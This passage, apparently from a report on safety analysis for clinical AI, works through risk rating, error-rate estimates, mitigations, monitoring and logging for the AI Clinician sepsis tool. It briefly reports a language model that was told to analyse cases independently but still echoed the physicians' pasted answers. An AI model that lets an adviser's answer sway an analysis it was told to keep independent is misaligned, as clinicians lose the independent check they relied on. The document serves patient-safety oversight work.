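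Their treatment of severity is weaker still. Analysts rate how severe the outcome would be with each safeguard in place, average the ratings and round down to the more severe level. In one of the thesis's examples, a guard rail on a mountain path does nothing to soften a fall, so the severity stays at 1 (catastrophic). A safety net makes the fall harmless, which is a 4. The average is 2.5, which rounds down to 2 (critical). The net alone would be rated 4, so adding the guard rail makes the severity rating worse, even though the net would still catch a hiker who falls.

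A hospital also cannot use the matrix to decide where to start. Before anyone has proposed a safeguard, every scenario scores 0 for effectiveness, and only severity separates them. The matrix is more useful later, for finding severe scenarios that still depend entirely on training. Gregorian and Yoo sensibly recommend that the people who devise the safeguards should not also rate the severity, since they may overrate their own work.

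### Combining measured rates

Where a hospital has data, it can estimate a frequency directly. For the AI Clinician, the records study by Festor and colleagues supplies one half of the calculation and their intensive-care simulation the other. The original program recommended an unsafe option at 20,079 of 984,269 data points, or 2.04%. In the simulation, doctors failed to stop 17% of unsafe suggestions. Multiplying the two gives:

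0.0204 × 0.17 ≈ 0.0035, or about 3.5 per 1,000 decisions

If the true share of unsafe suggestions that doctors fail to stop is between 9% and 25%, then between 1.8 and 5.1 unsafe suggestions get past them per 1,000 decisions. Statistical methods give slightly different intervals, and the range of 10% to 27% given earlier leads to 2.0 to 5.5. A unit with ten septic patients and a suggestion for each patient every four hours makes 60 decisions a day. At a rate of 3.5 per 1,000, one unsafe suggestion would get past the doctor about every five days.

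That figure only illustrates the method, because the two studies define "unsafe" differently. In the records, a suggestion counted as unsafe if it met one of four rules about doses and readings, and doctors might be right to accept some of those suggestions. In the simulation, the unsafe suggestions were extreme and therefore easier to notice, so doctors would probably miss more of a real tool's errors.

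"Not stopped" is also ambiguous. If asking for a senior opinion counts as stopping the advice, doctors let through only about 8% of it, and the result falls to 1.6 per 1,000.

The tool's errors and the doctors' errors may also be correlated. The multiplication is valid only if doctors would stop the tool's real errors as often as they stopped the invented ones. Suppose a quarter of the unsafe suggestions come from a false reading that the doctor also sees on the monitor, and doctors stop only 20% of those. If they still stop 83% of the rest, they miss about 33% overall, and the estimate rises to 6.7 per 1,000. That is outside both ranges, which reflect only the uncertainty from the small number of trials in the simulation.

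Even an accurate figure would not show that the tool makes the ward more dangerous, because clinicians without the tool made the same four kinds of decision at 2.2% of the data points. To find out whether the tool helps or harms, a hospital would have to compare the doses patients receive with and without it. The calculation is still worth doing because the team has to write down which rates it has and which it has taken from elsewhere.

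### Severe scenarios with no recorded events

The most worrying scenarios may have no recorded events. A team filling in an FMEA table will be tempted to give such a scenario the lowest occurrence rating, which can rank a possible death below a common inconvenience.

A safer rule is to rank the scenario by severity alone. If it could kill or permanently injure a patient, and the analysts can describe each step leading to that harm, it belongs in the top group. It should stay in that group until the developers have made it impossible, or until the hospital has seen enough relevant decisions without an event to bring the upper 95% bound on the event rate (roughly 3 divided by the number of decisions) below a limit the hospital chose beforehand.

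If the hospital will tolerate the misplaced-sensor scenario in no more than 1 in 10,000 decisions, 2,000 decisions without an event are too few to lower its ranking, because the bound is still about 1 in 670. The hospital needs 30,000 decisions without an event, which would take the unit with ten septic patients 500 days. If the scenario can arise only when a patient's true pressure is low, which is the case for one decision in ten, the wait is nearly 14 years. Someone also has to look for the event during that whole period.

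The top group may still be too large to tackle at once, particularly after an STPA, in which many scenarios end in a death. The team can then start with scenarios in which a single mistake or false reading could harm the patient with no independent check to catch it. The misplaced sensor would rank near the top because it misleads both the tool and the doctor. A nurse can provide an independent check by repeating the reading with a cuff, but only if someone has a reason to ask for a repeat.

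For the rarest scenarios, waiting for data is impractical. If the hospital would tolerate only one event in a million decisions, the same unit would have to run for about 137 years without an event to show that the rate is that low, and the developers would have replaced the software many times by then. The hospital has to judge these scenarios by the safeguards against them.

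## Choosing mitigations and checking that they work

Once a team has decided which scenarios to tackle first, it chooses mitigations. MIL-STD-882E, the US military safety standard, lists five kinds, from most to least effective. A team moves down the list only when the better options are not feasible or do not reduce the risk enough. The table applies the list to the 08:00 scenario, in which averaging hides a collapse in blood pressure and the AI Clinician suggests no vasopressor.

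| Kind of remedy | Meaning in the standard | Example for the 08:00 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Choose a design in which it cannot occur | Use the latest readings instead of a four-hour average |
| Limit what the tool can recommend | Change the design so that harm is rarer or milder | Stop the tool from suggesting almost no treatment when pressure is very low |
| Add an independent check | Add a device that interrupts the chain of events | A separate program compares the suggestion with the live monitor and removes it if they conflict |
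| Warn | Alert people to the danger | The screen flags that pressure has changed since the tool read the data |
| Train | Use signs, procedures and training | Staff learn which hours a suggestion covers |

Using the latest readings removes only the tool's contribution to the hazard, because doctors can undertreat low pressure without any tool. The standard counts only engineered devices as independent checks, so asking a second doctor to look is a procedure and belongs in the bottom row. A second doctor may also be distracted, whereas MammoBot's rule that the robot must wait for a stable posture still works when the radiographer is distracted.

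A limit on the tool's recommendations is also stronger than a penalty during training. After Festor and colleagues retrained the AI Clinician with penalties for unsafe doses, it recommended fewer of them but still recommended some. A limit blocks them completely, and it does less harm if it restricts the tool rather than the doctor. For example, if the tool may never suggest the maximum vasopressor dose for a patient with high blood pressure, a doctor treating a brain injury that calls for high pressure can still order it. The same rule in the infusion pump could block treatment that the patient needs.

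### When the obvious remedy is the weakest

The name of a category tends to suggest a remedy. "Overreliance" describes something the operator does, so managers remind operators to stay alert. "Operator preparedness" suggests a training course, and "unpredictable output" suggests a notice that the tool can be erratic. All three remedies are near the bottom of the list.

*Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* grades hospitals' recommendations on a similar scale. It rates training and education as weak because they depend on people changing their behaviour. One of its examples of a strong recommendation is to alter an electronic form so that only a registrar or someone more senior can authorise changes to the criteria for an emergency call. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* adds that investigators should find out why earlier training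 failed before they recommend it again.

Reminders are particularly unsuited to preventing overreliance, which Ibrahim and colleagues describe as usually unintentional. A doctor who does not realise that they have stopped checking will probably agree with the reminder and carry on. Experience is not enough protection either. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Reminders are unlikely to close a gap that remains this large after years of practice.

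MIL-STD-882E says teams should avoid using training and procedures as the only remedy for hazards that could kill or permanently disable someone. The table gives some alternatives for the AI Clinician.

| Category | Usual remedy | Stronger remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable output | Warn staff that advice can be erratic | Limit how far the suggested dose can jump; give no advice outside the operating envelope |
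| Overreliance | Remind staff to stay alert | Remove advice that conflicts with live readings; show the current infusion rate beside the suggested one |
| Operator preparedness | Run a course | Let registrars reject advice without a consultant's approval; roster enough staff to leave time for checking |

The order is a rule of thumb, and a well-run drill may do more good than a badly designed limit. Drills may be unavoidable for outages, since no change to the tool can help while it is off.

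### Remedies that researchers have tested

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for overreliance into those that make people weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them judge how reliable the tool is. The best-known remedy of the first kind is to show the tool's advice only after the operator has committed to a view.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomised 70 American physicians to see a language model's analysis of a case either before or after giving their own. Average scores were 85% when physicians saw the model's analysis first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% for physicians without the model. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the model's analysis first did 8.9% better. The model scored higher than unaided physicians,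 so physicians had more to gain from following it than from resisting it. The trial therefore provides little evidence about which order is safer when the advice is wrong.

It also revealed a new problem. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the model along with the case. The developers had told the model to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but they seem to have influenced it anyway. Its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. Asking the doctor to commit first can therefore make the second opinion less independent. A hospital that uses a language model should withhold the doctor's answer until the model has given its own. The AI Clinician does not use the doctor's planned dose, so it would not have this problem.

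In the intensive-care simulation by Festor and colleagues, doctors also chose a dose before they saw the advice, but still failed to stop 17% of the unsafe suggestions. Having users decide before they see the advice may help, but it is not enough on its own.

Another idea is to make the advice less prescriptive, so that physicians have to think for themselves. Sivaraman and colleagues tested this by giving some physicians a single recommended treatment, some a few options to consider and some a list of options to avoid. Physicians chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions with the single recommendation, 47.9% with the options to consider and 42.9% with the options to avoid. Only the difference between the single recommendation and the options to avoid was statistically clear, and it went against the idea that less prescriptive advice improves decisions. A poor list of options to avoid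 also created a risk that physicians would reject good treatments. They chose the listed treatments, some of which were good, 4.1% of the time, down from 15.5% without advice.

Showing users a model's uncertainty has had mixed results. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores helped people match their trust to the model's reliability. But Ibrahim and colleagues note that reliable uncertainty is still hard to calculate for language models, and a wrong confidence score could make matters worse. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment that presented advice in several ways. The advice was right 75% of the time. Overall, participants overrode about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice. Richer displays changed how often people followed the advice but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

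It would be safer for the AI Clinician to withhold suggestions below a minimum confidence level than to show a warning, which a busy doctor may ignore.

Explanations are no more dependable. Doctors in the intensive-care simulation did not look at explanations more when the advice was unsafe. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce overreliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. They may work better when people have to do something with them. *First Impressions* cites a study by Li and colleagues in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes.

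A second opinion is useful only if it is independent. *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* points out that a clinician and a model usually work from the same incomplete data, so their agreement does not confirm that either is right. Nor does agreement from a senior colleague who hears the tool's suggestion by phone and looks at the same chart. Ideally, the colleague should examine the patient and choose a dose before hearing the suggestion.

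Extra alerts can do harm. Festor and colleagues mention an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on past data. In their simulation paper they write that it worsened outcomes in real use, but in their earlier paper they say only that a trial showed "possible harm in some contexts". Staff also respond less to alarms when there are too many. *Application of digital and intelligent intervention in medication errors of metformin* describes an alert meant to avoid this, which appears only if a patient has abnormal kidney function and orders for both the diabetes drug metformin and a particular kind of CT scan. A hospital that adds an alert to the AI Clinician should likewise restrict it to cases that need action, and count how often staff dismiss it.

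Outage drills have the weakest evidence. The colonoscopy studies measured how doctors performed without AI but did not test whether practice helped them. *Ethical, Medicolegal, and Organisational Pressures Shape Patient Safety at Hospital Interfaces*, a qualitative study from Romania, recommends reliable backups for computer downtime. That advice is sensible, but it does not show that drills work. A hospital can gather its own evidence by timing staff as they set a suitable dose in their first drill and again six months later.

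### One scenario from cause to test

The best remedy for the 08:00 scenario is to stop using four-hour averages, but that requires retraining and revalidating the tool. Until that is done, the hospital can add an independent check. The table shows a possible entry in the hospital's records. The dose and pressure limits come from the records study by Festor and colleagues, and the other figures are illustrative.

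| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Cause | The tool averages four hours of readings, which hides a recent collapse in pressure |
| Requirement | A separate program checks the displayed suggestion against the monitor every minute. If mean arterial pressure is below 55 and the suggestion is no vasopressor and at most 20 millilitres of fluid an hour, the program removes the suggestion and states that pressure has fallen |
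| Software test | Take 3,000 cases, each from a different patient, in which the tool suggests almost no treatment. Insert a lasting collapse in pressure at a random time |
| Pass criterion | The program removes all 3,000 suggestions within two minutes of the collapse |
| False-removal test | Run 3,000 similar cases without a real collapse, including brief false dips caused by movement |
| Pass criterion | The program removes no more than 20 suggestions |
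| Test with doctors | Thirty doctors each treat a simulated patient whose pressure collapses just after the suggestion appears |
| Pass criterion | All 30 start suitable treatment within ten minutes, or give a sound reason for waiting |

MIL-STD-882E requires teams to verify that a mitigation is in place and to validate that it works. The software tests are for verification, and the test with doctors is for validation. A program could remove every bad suggestion on time and still fail to protect patients if doctors took the blank space to mean that no treatment was necessary.

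If the program removes all 3,000 suggestions, the upper 95% bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%. If it makes 20 false removals in 3,000 cases, the upper bound on its false-removal rate is just below 1%. The test with doctors is much less precise, because even if all 30 pass, up to about 10% of doctors might fail in the same situation. Another 30 doctors should therefore use the original screen, so the team can see whether the new one makes a difference.

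The hospital also has to record the risk that remains. The program will not react to a pressure of 58, even though that is well below the usual target of 65. If the sensor is positioned too low and reads too high, the program receives the same false pressure as the tool. Doctors may also learn to treat a suggestion that stays on the screen as evidence that the patient's pressure is fine.

The hospital created this last risk by adding the check. To catch such risks, Hong and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis for each new control. After adding a monitoring dashboard with automatic alerts to their hiking app, they realised that nothing in the design ensured that anyone would look at it, or keep looking after too many notifications. For the AI Clinician, the team should add "doctor relies on the pressure check" to its list of scenarios. Whoever has the authority to accept the remaining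 risk should do so before the tool reaches patients.

### Oversight in air traffic control

Tests before launch cannot cover everything, so someone has to monitor the tool in service. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) provides a template for planning that monitoring and applies it to an example from air traffic control, where AI tools predict aircraft paths, warn of possible collisions and recommend ways to avoid them.

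Controllers and their supervisors oversee the system from minute to minute. A controller can accept, change or override a recommendation, or check it with a pilot or colleague. Controllers and supervisors can also switch off a malfunctioning system and call for technical help. Over weeks and months, engineers, developers and experienced controllers look for patterns in the errors. Compliance staff check that the organisation follows the rules, and can suspend a system.

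Most organisations test changes in simulation before using them, often for several weeks without an incident. Many also have a backup system that does just enough to let every aircraft land safely.

Gaube and colleagues note that this oversight could still fail because controllers may be too busy, or because it may be unclear whether the controller or the supervisor is responsible. They use the example to illustrate the template and do not measure whether the oversight prevents accidents. Their main measure of success is the number and severity of safety incidents, but serious incidents are so rare that it could take years to notice that oversight had become worse. They also suggest logging errors that cause no incident, which is more useful because it gives analysts more events to count.

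A hospital would have to adapt the arrangement because a consultant may be asleep at home during a night shift, whereas an air traffic supervisor oversees the whole shift. Someone on the ward therefore needs the authority to switch off the AI Clinician, and staff need a paper dosing protocol to use instead.

### What to log in service

In the air traffic example, the organisation logs the tool's intermediate calculations and which recommendations controllers accept or reject, and investigators can replay an incident. For the AI Clinician, the log should include the averaged readings and which of the 750 states the tool chose. An investigator looking into the 08:00 case would then see an average pressure of 73 beside a live reading of 52, and could find the cause in minutes.

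| What to log | What the hospital can count with it |
|---|---|
| Every suggestion, including those that the pressure check removes | How often the tool gives bad advice |
| Whether a doctor opened the suggestion | How many decisions the advice could have influenced |
| The dose the doctor planned before seeing the advice | How often the advice changed a decision |
| The final dose, and the reason for any override | Acceptances and overrides, and flaws that staff keep noticing |
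| Blood pressure and dose changes over the next few hours; survival | Outcomes after accepted and overridden advice |
| The start and end of each outage | Outages per hour of operation |

The planned dose lets the hospital distinguish reliance on the tool from agreement with it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first decision already agrees with the advice, because the person may have ignored the tool.

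Suppose doctors open 1,500 suggestions in a month. Their planned dose already matches the suggestion in 1,200 cases, and they switch to the tool's dose in 120 of the other 300. The acceptance rate is 88% (1,320 of 1,500), but only the 300 disagreements are informative about reliance. Reviewers find that in 40 of these disagreements, the doctor's planned dose was safe and the tool's was not. Doctors switched to the unsafe dose in 10 of those 40 cases, so the overreliance rate is 25%, with a 95% interval of about 13% to 41%.

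Entering a planned dose takes time, so the hospital could ask doctors to do it for only a random sample of decisions. The hospital should also not treat a higher death rate after overrides as proof that the overrides were mistakes, because doctors may override the tool most often for their sickest patients.

### What should reopen the analysis

Under MIL-STD-882E, safety work continues after a system enters service and accounts for changes to its software, hardware, interfaces, users and tasks. If a known hazard turns out to be riskier than the team thought, someone with the right authority has to accept the higher risk. A hospital should decide in advance which events will trigger a review.

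| Trigger | Example | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Developers shorten the four-hour blocks | Case-by-case comparison with the old version; the tests of the pressure check; staff predictions of where the tool fails |
| New user group | Nurses start to receive the advice directly | Control structure, authority to reject advice, ratings for detection |
| Drift in inputs | A new cancer unit changes the mix of patients | Operating envelope; error rates for the new group |
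| Unexpected event | A patient comes to harm in a way that matches no scenario | The scenario itself, then a search for others that the team missed for the same reason |

Drift is the hardest of these to notice because nobody decides to cause it. Babic and colleagues distinguish two forms. In covariate shift, the patients change, for example when a hospital opens a cancer unit. The hospital can detect this by comparing each month's readings with those from the original tests. In concept drift, the relationship between the readings and the outcome changes. If a new antibiotic improved survival, patients with the same readings might need different doses of fluid. A check on the readings alone would miss this, so the hospital also has to keep reviewing a sample of the tool's advice.

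An event can show that the hazard analysis is incomplete even if nobody is hurt. For example, a nurse might notice at the last moment that a suggestion belongs to the patient in the next bed, a scenario the analysis does not list.

A team rarely has to start again when it reopens the analysis. If it recorded which assumptions each scenario depends on, it can find the scenarios affected by a change. If nurses begin to receive the advice, for example, the team would look for every scenario that assumes the reader can change the dose.
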